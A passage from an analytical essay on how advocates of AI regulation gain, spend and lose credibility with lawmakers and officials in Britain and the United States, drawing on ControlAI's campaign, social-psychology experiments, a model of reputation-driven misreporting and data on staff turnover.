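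*ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) claims that the group's work led to both debates and to hearings in the Canadian Parliament. García Martínez says only that peers raised the threat in the Lords. The speaker on 8 January had first addressed the subject in his twenties, so his interest didn't come from a briefing.

ControlAI's influence is much easier to trace in the case of Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who has written that he joined the coalition supporting its call for binding regulation. In March 2026, with ControlAI's help, he drafted an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. On 8 September he introduced a bill that ControlAI had drawn up to ban superintelligence, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The bill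 would create new criminal offences and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. ControlAI had barely begun its briefings two years earlier.

Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, but *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that it was "exploring" narrower measures on national security risks. Private members' bills like this one very rarely become law because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support.

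The Commons chamber held its first debate on regulating advanced AI on 19 November. Davies (2026) reported in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* that Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, would call for binding rules and for Britain to use its G20 presidency to lead international talks. The September letter had also mentioned the G20 presidency, so ControlAI's campaign may have helped to shape the request. But AI agents had by then breached government systems in Australia and the United States, which gave MPs ample reason to hold a debate even without the campaign.

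ControlAI says it has given more than 100 briefings to members of Congress and their staff. By September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and some progressive Democrats were pushing for a ban on superintelligence (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). It is unclear whether ControlAI's briefings helped persuade Sanders. The group says it works with legislators abroad on such bans.

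### Reasons to discount the meetings

Wasil himself warns against treating meetings as influence. He notes that staffers are supposed to be kind to visitors and won't tell them that a meeting was a waste of time. He therefore looked for people who sent him further questions, introduced him to colleagues or wanted to work on proposals, which only a minority did. ControlAI's request for a signature avoids much of this problem, since an MP who is merely being polite has no need to publicly endorse a warning about extinction.

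Still, signing may be a smaller commitment than it looks. Signatories ask the government to deliver "on its promise", so a Labour MP could sign without opposing party policy. ControlAI reports that it started with cold outreach to all lawmakers, and by May 2026 it had held about 160 meetings, enough for roughly one lawmaker in nine. The members who agreed to a briefing were probably more receptive than the rest, so the high rate of signing among them can't be applied to the others.

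More seriously, the lawmakers who are easiest to meet often have the least power. In Congress, committee chairs largely decide which bills get a hearing, and a junior aide to an ordinary member has little influence over that. ControlAI's supporters are mostly backbenchers, peers and members of devolved legislatures, which have no authority over national security. One supporter, Viscount Camrose, was minister for AI during the Bletchley summit. The government was declining to make binding rules while he held that post. He now supports such rules but is out of office.

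Backbenchers do have some powers of their own, and Alex Sobel used two of them within six months. Some will also become ministers. Luciana Berger, the Labour peer who leads ControlAI's campaign in Parliament, was pleased that Burnham's new AI minister would attend cabinet, according to *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026). That brings AI nearer to the centre of government, but it doesn't bring ControlAI's supporters any closer to the decision.

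Newcomers also had good timing. Wasil doubts that he could have got so many meetings on any other subject, and in May 2023 many people in Congress felt they should understand AI but didn't. The demand for explanations lasted longer than he feared. In April 2025, an American advocate quoted by García Martínez met a congressional office director who needed materials explaining what a data centre is. García Martínez's own campaign began a year after the Bletchley summit, when interest in extinction risk had cooled.

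Officials were unusually interested in AI when Wasil met their staff, but they will be during an AI crisis too, so this is a weak objection to using his experience to test whether credibility is slow to gain in a crisis. The competition might differ, though. Few other people had briefed the staff he met on extinction risk, whereas in an emergency every company and think tank with an opinion will be writing to the same offices. A newcomer's email might then do much worse than his did, even though the staff reading it would be more eager for advice.

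Wasil wrote as someone from CAIS, and staff may have replied more because of the organisation than because of him. But CAIS was only about a year old, and most of its fame came from the statement it published halfway through his trip. He had also joined it only two months before he sent the emails. If its name helped him get replies, his case suggests that a newcomer can gain credibility quickly by joining the right organisation. The emailed fact sheets during Covid-19 suggest the same, because legislators responded to researchers they had probably never met.

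### What newcomers have not obtained

ControlAI's success in Parliament has not extended to ministers. lgonza counts at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, 314 of them at DSIT. ControlAI had about one ministerial meeting, and none at DSIT. The comparison is uneven because ControlAI had concentrated on Parliament, and ministers have many reasons to meet a company that plans to build data centres. ControlAI has also briefed the prime minister's office. But ministers decide whether a bill gets parliamentary time, and on current evidence the campaign has had little chance to persuade them in person.

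| Route | Example | Time taken | What it obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government service | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Civil service careers, then three years | A briefing in No. 10 and a contribution to an official report |
| Secondment | Jess Whittlestone | About five years of AI policy work | One day a week inside DSIT |
| Answering questions | CeSIA | Weeks or months | A further, more sensitive question |
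| Public forecasts | Daniel Kokotajlo | Nearly four years | A reader in the White House |
| Cold outreach to staff | Akash Wasil | Two months | 50 to 70 meetings and about four allies |
| Cold outreach to lawmakers | ControlAI | Sixteen months | 125 signatures, then a bill four months later |
| Famous signatories | The extinction statement | Days, after decades of scientific work | Public responses from heads of government |

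These are mostly people's own accounts of their successes, and newcomers whose emails went unanswered have had less reason to write about it. The times they report are therefore closer to what a capable newcomer can hope for than to what an average one should expect.

Even so, they are enough to reject the claim that access takes a long time to gain. Newcomers have got meetings in weeks, and public support and a bill before Parliament in under two years. No government has yet adopted a newcomer's main proposal against its own inclination, but the slow routes haven't achieved that either, at least on AI. In 2023 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which had far better contacts than ControlAI, asked for binding rules on the most capable models, and the government turned it down too.

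The slow routes led to work inside government, which newcomers seem to lack. DSIT had to trust Whittlestone's judgement and discretion to let her advise its policy teams from within. García Martínez could get a signature without such trust, because she gave members a list of famous names and let them judge for themselves. A minister who has to decide by the evening may not have time to read a list, and these campaigns provide no example of a minister acting on a newcomer's word alone.

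## Should advisers save their credibility or spend it on unwelcome views?

An adviser who has won an official's trust must decide how to use it. Suppose a scientist has briefed a ministry on AI for three years and is well regarded there. She privately believes governments should stop companies from building more capable systems, and she expects the minister to find this absurd. She could tell him now, or stick to milder proposals and wait for a crisis to make him more willing to listen.

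People who advise waiting tend to think that advisers build up credibility through good service and use it up by voicing strange opinions. The idea comes from social psychology.

### Conform first, differ later

Hollander (1958), in *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit*, wanted to explain why groups choose leaders who follow their norms and then let those leaders change them. He proposed that each member has "idiosyncrasy credit", the good opinion he has built up among the others, which determines how far he can depart from their expectations before they punish him. A member earns credit early on by doing what the others expect and being good at the group's work. Later he can behave in ways they wouldn't accept from a newcomer. If he runs out of credit, they stop treating him as one of them.

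Credit also comes from qualities unrelated to the work, such as charm or standing in the wider world. A person builds credit separately with each group, so a proposal that would ruin an adviser's standing at the Treasury might do her no harm at the defence ministry. Hollander thought the same departure from a group's norms harms a well-regarded member less than a marginal one, which is a good reason to build up credit before voicing unwelcome views.

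But he didn't think playing safe always preserves it. Groups expect some people to innovate, and a leader who "adopts a passive and ostensibly safe course" can lose status. An adviser hired to warn a ministry of dangers is in much the same position if she never warns it of any.

Hollander's credit is permission to differ, which is not quite the same as credibility. Officials may tolerate an odd opinion from a valued adviser without acting on it.

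Hollander tested the theory in *Competence and Conformity in the Acceptance of Influence* (1960). Small groups of engineering students played 15 rounds of a game in which they had to agree on a choice. One member of each group was secretly working for Hollander and gave the right answer in most rounds. He also broke the group's agreed procedures by, for example, speaking out of turn or questioning majority rule, and Hollander varied when this happened. The groups followed his suggestions more often as his record of right answers grew. He had less influence when he broke the rules from the start than when he followed them at first and broke them later.

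This supports saving credibility, but the students could see within minutes whether he was right. He also broke only rules of conduct, and the students welcomed his suggestions because they won points. The scientist at the ministry behaves as expected, but the minister would object to her advice.

In 2014 Peter Wildeford, who now works on AI policy, gave effective altruists similar advice in a blog post on "weirdness points". He argued that people will accept only so much strangeness from any one person, so someone with an unusual cause should dress and behave conventionally and shouldn't promote every other unusual cause at the same time. This is sensible advice about oddities that an adviser can easily give up, but it is less helpful when her main message to the minister is the strangest thing about her.

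### Dissenters who never conform

Later experiments complicate the idea that credibility is a balance to save and spend. In *Innovation Credit*, Abrams, Randsley de Moura and colleagues (2008) asked people to judge group members who leaned towards a rival group's opinions. Participants gave future leaders more licence to do this than ordinary members, but didn't give established or former leaders the same extra licence. Participants had no history with any of these leaders, so the experiments don't test credit earned through years of good work. They do suggest that people expect new ideas from someone who is about to take over. An adviser may have more freedom to say something surprising in her first month than she thinks, and she could lose that freedom if she waits until her fifth year.

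Some dissenters persuade people without conforming first. *Conformity and Deviance*, a textbook chapter, describes a 1969 experiment by Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux in which groups of six, including two people working for the experimenters, judged the colour of 36 blue slides. When those two called every slide green, the other four said "green" in 8.42% of their answers, and 32% of them said it at least once. When the two were inconsistent and called only 24 of the slides green, they lost most of this small influence, and the share of "green" answers fell to 1.25%.

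Robert Bray and colleagues compared the two strategies directly in 1982. Both changed some minds, and conforming first worked better in groups of men.

Consistent dissenters still usually lose. In research on mock juries, according to *Conformity and Deviance*, the majority's opinion wins about 90% of the time and the minority's about 5%. Dissenters may change people's private opinions more than their public ones. In a 1983 experiment by Maass and Clark, participants read a summary of a discussion of gay rights in which four people took one side and one took the other. Participants who expected the group to learn their opinions moved towards the majority's view, while those who expected to keep their opinions private moved towards the minority's. An adviser with an unpopular view may persuade more officials than she realises, but their agreement is of limited use when she needs votes if they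 keep it private.

### When an honest adviser distorts the advice

When an adviser keeps quiet to protect her standing, policymakers lose information. Hollander's theory leaves out this loss, but it is central to Morris's model, in which a well-intentioned adviser may lie now so that people will believe her later. Sobel's adviser, by contrast, is self-interested and tells the truth for a while so that he can profit from a lie later.

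Morris (1997), in an early draft, gives the example of a social scientist who is not racist but whose conclusion on one question matches what many racists recommend. Reporting it would improve the policy under discussion, but it would also make the policymaker more likely to think she is racist and discount her later advice, even if she turns out to be right this time. She may therefore misreport her conclusion for the policymaker's own good.

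A simplified example with illustrative numbers shows how this happens. An official must decide on a modest AI rule this year and a drastic one next year, and each has a 50% chance of being needed. Her adviser has evidence that points the right way 90% of the time. She thinks he is equally likely to be honest or a zealot who recommends every rule regardless of the evidence. She learns after each decision whether the rule was needed. If she assumes that honest advisers report their evidence truthfully, her trust in him changes from its initial 50% as follows.

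| His advice this year | What she learns later | Her trust that he is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the rule | It was needed | 47% |
| Adopt the rule | It was not needed | 9% |
| Don't adopt it | Either | 100% |

Because a zealot would always recommend the rule, an adviser who recommends it loses a little trust even if he is right, while one who advises against it is fully trusted even if he is wrong.

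The modest rule gains 2 points if it is needed and loses 3 if it isn't, so the official adopts it only if she is at least 60% sure it is needed. The drastic rule gains 10 points or loses 30, so she has to be at least 75% sure. While her trust in the adviser is at 50%, his recommendation makes her about 63% sure. That is enough for the modest rule but not for the drastic one, which she will adopt only if her trust in him is at least 77%.

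Now suppose that he is honest and sees evidence this year that the modest rule is needed. If he recommends it, she adopts it, for an expected gain of 1.5 points (0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3). But her trust in him falls below 50%, so she won't follow him on the drastic rule next year. If he advises against the modest rule, she gains nothing this year but trusts him completely afterwards. There is an even chance that next year's evidence will favour the drastic rule, which would then have an expected gain of 6 points (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30), so her full trust is worth 3 points. That is twice what she would gain this year if he told the truth, so he lies to her even though he wants only what is good for her.

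The official can work this out too. If honest advisers always advise against the modest rule, she can't learn from that advice whether she needs it. Only a zealot would recommend the rule, and zealots would do so regardless of the evidence, so this year's advice is useless to her either way. A shrewd zealot would also start advising against the rule, and the official would then learn less about whom to trust.

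If next year's stakes were lower, so that the drastic rule could gain only 4 points or lose 12, the policymaker's trust would be worth 1.2 points to the adviser, and he would do better to tell the truth now. Morris proves a more general result. When the current decision matters enough, there is a stable outcome in which an honest adviser always tells the truth. When it matters too little compared with the adviser's reputation, the advice conveys no information. Honest advisers therefore have the most reason to speak plainly in a crisis, which is also when self-interested advisers have the most reason to lie.

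How advice gets distorted depends on what the official suspects. If the official worries more about incompetence than bias, an honest adviser is tempted to hide only very surprising findings, because poor researchers are more likely to report those by mistake. Morris notes that a scientist may do better to build a reputation on conservative findings before revealing radical ones. Officials may suspect people who warn of extinction from AI of either bias or incompetence.

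### The quarrel over plain speaking about AI

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour accuse many people who worry about AI of acting much like the adviser in the example. Leahy and Alfour co-founded Conjecture, the AI safety company where Miotti worked. They report meeting many people who privately wanted progress towards human-level AI to stop, thought this was infeasible, and publicly supported something milder so that others would take them seriously.

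Their main example was support for responsible scaling policies, under which an AI company promises to add safeguards, or to pause, as its models become more capable. Leahy and Alfour call this concealment lying, even when every public statement is true, because it predictably misleads people about what the speaker believes. *On Lies and Liars*, a follow-up essay, defends this definition, which covers omission and even accidental misdirection. Many people would find it too broad, since few would call a doctor a liar for recommending exercise without mentioning that she would also like to ban cigarettes.

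Leahy and Alfour's argument that moderation fails is stronger. They say people repeatedly told them that they were in the minority and that most of the AI safety community accepted continued scaling. Each person who held back to seem reasonable therefore made the position look more extreme and made it riskier to state. Leahy and Alfour concede that speaking openly will hurt the speaker in the short term, but expect better results if many people do it at once. Hollander's theory can't easily account for this problem because it mostly takes the group's expectations as given when a member decides what to say, whereas here they depend partly on what members have been too cautious to say.

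In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), the institute's president, Nate Soares, again argues for voicing unwelcome views. He describes a dinner with an elected official where the boldest concern other guests would raise was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official was more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, and thought this could start in as little as three years. *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, which Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, adds that listeners notice when someone argues from a concern she considers secondary. They may conclude that she is confused or hiding something, and trust her less either way. Rules against deepfakes, or even against AI-assisted bioterrorism, also wouldn't stop anyone from building superintelligence.

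The people under attack had good replies. Paul Christiano, whom Leahy and Alfour had named, answered that he had never hidden his views. He often said that building AI later and more slowly would reduce the risk, usually adding that this would be costly and politically difficult. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, objected that many of the accused didn't hold the belief they were accused of hiding. He roughly estimated the chance of catastrophe at 35%, falling to 25% if an executive order paused the scaling of models in 2024, 5% with a well-designed regulator, and 3% with an international halt of ten years or more that included chip production. Someone with these estimates could sincerely campaign for a regulator and think a simple pause was the weaker policy.

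Greenblatt also compared the moderates to people who advocate partial cuts in nuclear weapons without mentioning that world peace would be better. But he agreed that people should state clearly what an ideal policy would be, and found it "sketchy" to withhold true opinions to gain power. The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Another commenter, Joe Collman, suggested that organisations could state both their ideal policy and the one they were currently requesting, which would answer much of the complaint with little downside.

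Eric Neyman, who worked with Christiano, objected to the accusation of bad faith because nobody can argue productively with someone who treats their words as a tactic. He also pointed out that ControlAI had been attacking responsible scaling policies anonymously. Its website had only just named Miotti as director. This anonymity was awkward for the campaign's allies, who were demanding that everyone state their beliefs in public.

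Another commenter, who had talked to people in policy jobs while evaluating grants, replied to Leahy and Alfour by describing a common case in which someone argues for regulation by warning that AI could help people make biological weapons. The person believes this but worries more about AI itself taking control, which they think sounds less plausible. The commenter didn't consider the omission a lie, but would consider it one if the person understated the risk of a takeover when asked about it directly.

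The most important reply is that an adviser who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% would mislead an official if she spoke with the conviction of someone who puts it at 95%. At a hearing in March 2023, a senator asked Jason Matheny of RAND how much risk artificial general intelligence posed and how soon it might matter. Matheny answered, "I don't know", called it a very difficult question, and recommended measures that would be useful whether the technology was near or far. He may have answered this way out of tact or because it was exactly what he thought.

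Soares's advice doesn't require false certainty, since he stresses that "cowardice" refers to what people leave out, not to a modest tone. An adviser can say calmly that she thinks there is a one-in-four chance of disaster and that no government should accept such odds. The temptation is to tell the official only about the uncertainty and leave out the estimate.

### What each side can show

Soares's best evidence is the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Yudkowsky. Soares thinks they asked only seven national security professionals for comments. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said there was no time. The qualified statement came from Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre. He doubted that AI was on course to cause extinction but thought the proposals deserved serious consideration, so someone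 can take a blunt argument seriously without being convinced by it.

Soares acknowledges how selective this evidence is. Most elected officials declined to comment, as did most people who work in AI, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book privately would yet endorse it publicly. The security figures whose praise he quotes had all left government, so they had less to lose than serving officials. The private praise is what one would expect from Maass and Clark's experiment, though the politicians may also have been polite to an author.

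ControlAI's record in Britain is better evidence, because a third of the lawmakers García Martínez had briefed by May 2025 publicly signed its text about extinction. Alfour (2026), who originated the plan behind ControlAI's campaign, argues in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* that most policymakers have never heard about the danger. He thinks policy organisations worry too much about respectability because they mistake policymakers' ignorance for resistance.

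Advocates of moderation can cite official texts they contributed to, including the 2023 American executive order and the British report on voluntary safety practices. No government has adopted a text by ControlAI. But the moderates' larger requests, such as binding rules in Britain, also failed, and officials might have accepted the smaller ones even if the advisers had also stated their larger fears.

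Both sides also cite SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of advanced AI that the governor vetoed in 2024, as support for their view. One of its drafters told Soares that it had been slightly too controversial and might have passed in a milder form. Soares thinks it was too mild to make sense. Politicians such as Ted Cruz and J. D. Vance talked about AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary industry. Soares argues that the bill, which he describes as requiring little more than annual safety reports, gave them no reason to think that anyone's life was at stake.

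He acknowledges that the veto fits either explanation. His friend later found the book's endorsements surprising, but noted that plain speech working in 2025 doesn't show that it would have worked in 2023. AI had become far more capable in between, and that could have made officials receptive to almost any version of the argument.

A randomised trial could settle much of this. The same adviser could give some legislative offices a frank briefing about extinction and others a milder one about misuse, then record which offices asked for another meeting and which supported a proposal. The restaurant experiment in California shows that such a trial is feasible. So far, the evidence shows that frank advisers can get a hearing, but not that they do better than cautious ones.

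The case for answering a direct question truthfully is stronger. An official who later discovers that an adviser understated the risk has reason to doubt everything else the adviser has said.

### Alarms that come to nothing

An adviser who states an unwelcome view may lose some credibility, but at least the official has heard the view. She can also lose credibility without any benefit, most obviously by raising a false alarm.

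LeClerc and Joslyn tested how false alarms affect people's decisions in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015). Participants repeatedly decided whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and a recommendation from a decision aid. Salting cost money, but failing to salt before a freeze brought a large penalty. The researchers varied how often a recommendation to salt proved unnecessary. Participants made worse decisions when the false alarm rate was very high or very low, and reducing it slightly made no significant difference. Giving people the probability of a freeze improved their decisions and made them more likely to follow the advice.

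False alarms can also do harm outside the laboratory. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes in the United States killed and injured more people where a larger share of recent warnings had been false.

An adviser who warns of rare disasters can't avoid false alarms. If she speaks up whenever she sees a 20% chance of disaster, four out of five of her warnings will come to nothing even if her judgement is perfect. This gives uncertain advisers another reason to state their probabilities, because an official who heard "20%" each time can see that she was about right, while one who heard only "this is dangerous" will remember four mistakes.

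In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would misuse it. It released the full model that November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse, and critics still cite the episode when a company warns about a new model.

### The disgrace of an ally

Advisers can also lose credibility through someone else's conduct. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud a year later. He had been one of the largest donors to effective altruism and had funded work on AI risk and lobbying on pandemics. Most of the people he funded could not have known about the fraud.

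Prominent effective altruists had vouched for Bankman-Fried, so they had badly misjudged someone they knew. An official could reasonably have checked their recommendations of people and donors more carefully after that, but the mistake was very weak evidence about whether they understood AI.

The damage was probably smaller than many in the movement feared. Within a year of FTX's collapse, people from the same circles were working in DSIT and in Senate offices. The Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction still drew responses from heads of government in 2023, although the center had received about $6.5 million from FTX's philanthropic fund in 2022. But those payments made news only in October 2023, when FTX's administrators sought information about them, so the responses are weak evidence that the damage was small. The British government's insistence that Clifford was not a core effective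 altruist suggests that the label, at least, had become a liability, though criticism of donors' ties to AI companies could also explain that.

### Advice that suits the adviser

Officials also discount advice that would benefit the person giving it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for companies to slow AI development, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed him. He proposed a law that November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture".

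Amodei is in much the same position as the honest adviser in Morris's model. A chief executive who wanted to protect Anthropic from smaller rivals might also propose expensive rules, so the proposal is weak evidence of his motives. The waiting period would hold back the leading companies first, which counts against Sacks's interpretation, but a leader that slows down with everyone else keeps its lead. His rivals' support makes the plan less likely to be a trick to help Anthropic alone, but established companies that wanted to keep out newcomers would also support one another.

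Sacks had already accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture in October 2025, so Amodei probably had little credibility with him to lose. Sacks's reaction therefore doesn't show that the calls damaged Amodei's credibility. Amodei would be more persuasive to officials who haven't made up their minds if he visibly gave something up, as Hinton did when he left Google. Anthropic could commit to the waiting period before any law required it, though it might then fall behind companies that hadn't. Officials who still doubt his motives can ask people with no stake in an AI company whether the plan would work.

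## How fast do these assets lose value, and how early should they be built?

An adviser can lose her standing when the officials who trusted her leave, even if she has said nothing wrong. When Dario Amodei met Vice President Harris in May 2023, David Sacks was a venture capitalist with no government post. By early 2025, Harris was out of office and Sacks was advising the new president on AI. Whether ties built now will still be useful in a crisis depends on how often officials move on and how much credibility an adviser loses when they do.

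### How often officials move on

Congressional staff change jobs often. LegiStorm, a company that tracks them, publishes a turnover index, which its *About Turnover* defines as the annual salaries of the full-time staff who left an office during the year, divided by everything the office paid its staff. An index of 0.5 means that half the office, weighted by pay, left within a year. In 2025 the index averaged 0.72 in the House and 0.29 in the Senate (LegiStorm, 2026).

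The House figure is probably too high. LegiStorm calculated it before the House had released its pay records for the last quarter. If LegiStorm compared a full year's departures with nine months' pay, the true figure would be about 0.54. The year was also unusual, because the new administration hired many aides from Republican offices, where turnover was nearly 75% higher than in Democratic ones.

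Leaving an office doesn't always end a relationship. An aide who moves from a congressman's office to the White House may keep her good opinion of an adviser and can do more with it there, but the index counts her move as a departure. Other aides leave government altogether. LegiStorm (2026) counted a record 866 members and staff who left Congress for lobbying in 2025, 60% more than the year before. A former aide can still introduce an adviser to her old colleagues, though she no longer drafts laws.

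Members of Congress stay longer than their staff. By March 2026, 69 members, or one in eight, had said they would retire or run for another office, according to WYSU's *The record-setting pace of retirements from Congress continues, led by Republicans* (2025, later updated). The 56 in the House were the most in over three decades, but Brookings (2026) found that even the retiring Republicans, whose average tenure had dropped, had served about five terms, or ten years. Trump's cabinet has also been more stable than his senior White House staff. The cabinet had no high-profile departures in his first year back, while senior staff left faster than under earlier presidents, according to Bloomberg Government's *You’re Not Fired* (2026).

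British civil servants seem to move much less. In 2024/25, 8.9% of them left the civil service or changed departments, down from 12.7% the year before, according to the Institute for Government's *Whitehall Monitor 2026*. However, nobody publishes figures on moves within a department, and an AI adviser loses a contact when an official switches from AI to university funding, just as when one resigns. Recruitment freezes may also have kept people in place temporarily.

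| Officials | Latest figure | Main problem with the figure |
|---|---|---|
| House staff | Index of 0.72 in 2025 | Probably inflated; counts moves to other offices |
| Senate staff | Index of 0.29 in 2025 | Counts moves to other offices |
| Members of Congress | One in eight leaving their seats | Leaves out those who lost in November 2026 |
| British civil servants | 8.9% in 2024/25 | Leaves out moves within a department |
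| British technology secretaries | Three in about three and a half years | Covers one department |

The last row is a count for DSIT, not a rate for ministers in general. Leaving aside a temporary stand-in, its secretaries of state lasted about 14 months each. In Britain, it is therefore safer to build relationships with civil servants than with ministers, although ministers have more power.

A crisis also changes these rates. Britain's health department hired many people during the pandemic who then left. Its turnover was over 50% in 2022/23 and 25% in 2023/24. If everyone was equally likely to leave, fewer than four in ten of the staff at the start of that period were still there two years later. An adviser who earned the department's trust in 2020 would have had to earn much of it again by 2024. Hiring during a crisis also means that many officials are new to their posts, so nobody has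 had the chance to build relationships with them in those roles.

### Washington after the change of president

The executive order that RAND helped write lasted less than fifteen months before Trump revoked it on his first day back in office (Dunn, 2026, *The silent coup*). His administration also renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and, according to Sherm, narrowed its mission. Sherm adds that the National AI Advisory Committee has gone dormant and that the government dissolved the Cyber Safety Review Board in the middle of an investigation. Advisers typically earn seats on such boards through years of useful work, and those seats become worthless once the boards stop meeting.

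The advisers who gained access in 2025 had earned it in different ways. Sacks had hosted a fundraiser for Trump in June 2024, about six months before Trump chose him. Sriram Krishnan, another AI adviser, came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Michael Kratsios, who took over the White House science office, had been the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term and spent the Biden years in industry. His case supports the durability claim, since the relationship survived four years out of power, but it survived because the same president came back, which hardly ever happens in American politics.

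Heads of AI companies kept their access more reliably than anyone else. Sam Altman asked Congress for licensing in 2023. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval to release powerful models would be "disastrous", and he became what Dunn, quoting the New Yorker, calls "one of Trump's favoured tycoons". His new position suited the new administration, whatever his reasons for adopting it.

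In September 2026 the government faced something close to an AI crisis, after companies' models had broken into outside systems. Trump responded with a one-page White House accord, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as formalising self-regulation. The accord provides for outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards, and Trump called it "morally binding".

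Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, reportedly pitched the AI pact at a state dinner for the Chinese president and then drafted the text (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign. A source said Zuckerberg had begun thinking about the pact at the dinner, only the week before (Gold, 2026, *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*). Basu's report of the signing mentions company heads and a presidential adviser but no independent experts. The report is short and could have left them out, though there was little time to consult anyone.

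This is good evidence for a mild form of the necessity claim, because an adviser the president didn't already listen to had only about a week to change that. It is much weaker evidence for building ties years ahead. Meta had suspended Trump from Facebook in 2021, and in 2024 Trump was threatening Zuckerberg with prison, so any trust between them was less than two years old. Amodei was there too, although Basu calls him a "MAGA bogeyman" and the administration had declared his company a supply chain risk. He didn't need allies in the White House to be included, because a pact on AI safety without Anthropic would have looked odd.

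Some ideas outlasted their advocates' access to government. Outside testing of AI models was among the voluntary promises that companies made to Biden in 2023, and it reappeared in Trump's accord. The companies might have offered it anyway, since it commits them to little that a court could enforce. Still, a proposal can pass from one government to the next without the people who promoted it, and for some advocates that may matter more than keeping their own access to officials.

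The Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections and will take control of Congress in January 2027. They will then choose the committee chairs and hire most of the committees' staff. Ted Cruz, who attacked RAND's part in Biden's order, will lose the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. If an adviser kept in touch with Democratic staff during their two years in the minority, those ties will become more valuable without further work. The 24% fall in revenue for lobbyists who lost a senator suggests that such swings can be large. An organisation with friends in both parties is less close to each, but always has friends in the majority.

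### Britain under three prime ministers

Keir Starmer replaced Rishi Sunak as prime minister in July 2024, and Andy Burnham replaced Starmer two years later. British special advisers lose their jobs when their minister leaves office, so the people the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had briefed in No. 10 left with Sunak. But the civil servants who had worked with Jess Whittlestone at DSIT could stay.

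They then had to move in July 2026, when Burnham abolished the department. *Liz Kendall exits government as her tech department faces the axe* (Young, 2026) reports that the technology secretary left the government in the same reshuffle. Burnham also sacked her predecessor, Peter Kyle, who had become business secretary, so anyone who had spent two years getting to know Labour's technology secretaries lost both contacts at once.

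Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, describes how DSIT's work on AI was split up. The business department took over AI adoption, the culture department got the government's AI incubator, and a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet took charge of the AI Security Institute. Rachel Coldicutt, a technology consultant, told Ball that people in tech policy would have to speak to three times as many people as before and "start building relationships all over again". Another consultant expected to get nothing done before September or October. If a serious AI incident had happened that August, even a well-connected adviser might not have known whom to contact.

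Some people kept their access when the government changed. Demis Hassabis briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat, and in November 2024 he addressed Starmer's cabinet, where the science minister, Patrick Vallance, introduced him. Dunn, who interviewed dozens of officials and advisers, reports that Hassabis now presented AI as a solution to the government's problems. Ministers had spent their first months discovering how little money they had, and Simon Case, then head of the civil service, remembered "real enthusiasm" in the room.

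Vallance's career may help explain why the tie lasted. He was chief scientific adviser from 2018 to 2023, under four Conservative prime ministers, and then became a Labour minister. In July 2026 Burnham made him chair of a new AI Taskforce, reporting directly to the prime minister, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). A go-between like this can help an outsider stay credible when the government changes. But Starmer had been talking privately with Hassabis before the cabinet meeting, so Hassabis probably didn't depend on the introduction.

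His position as head of Google DeepMind is a simpler explanation, as it was for Sunak's meeting with him in May 2023. The same explanation covers Altman in Washington but not Matt Clifford, who advised both Sunak and Starmer and ran no AI company. Clifford was useful to both on their top priorities. Under Sunak he helped organise a safety summit, and under Starmer he wrote a plan for using AI to produce growth.

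Hassabis's message changed in much the same way. That doesn't make him insincere, since he had signed the 2023 statement on extinction and has long believed that AI could be both dangerous and enormously useful. Sunak asked him about the dangers, while Starmer's ministers needed to hear about the benefits. But his example offers little reassurance to someone who wants ties with officials in order to warn them, because his access lasted while the government's interest in the danger faded and its promised rules for the most powerful models didn't appear.

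The AI Security Institute has lasted better than most personal ties. A Conservative government founded it, a Labour one kept it, and Burnham moved it closer to himself. Researchers whom its staff trusted in 2023 could keep that trust through two changes of prime minister, at least where those staff had stayed. Institutions don't always last this well, as its American counterpart shows.

Officials' relationships can also outlast their time in office and later serve someone else. Sunak now advises Microsoft and Anthropic, and the former chancellor George Osborne works for OpenAI. A company may hire a minister whom a think tank spent years cultivating, and so gain his knowledge of how decisions are made.

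### What an early start is worth

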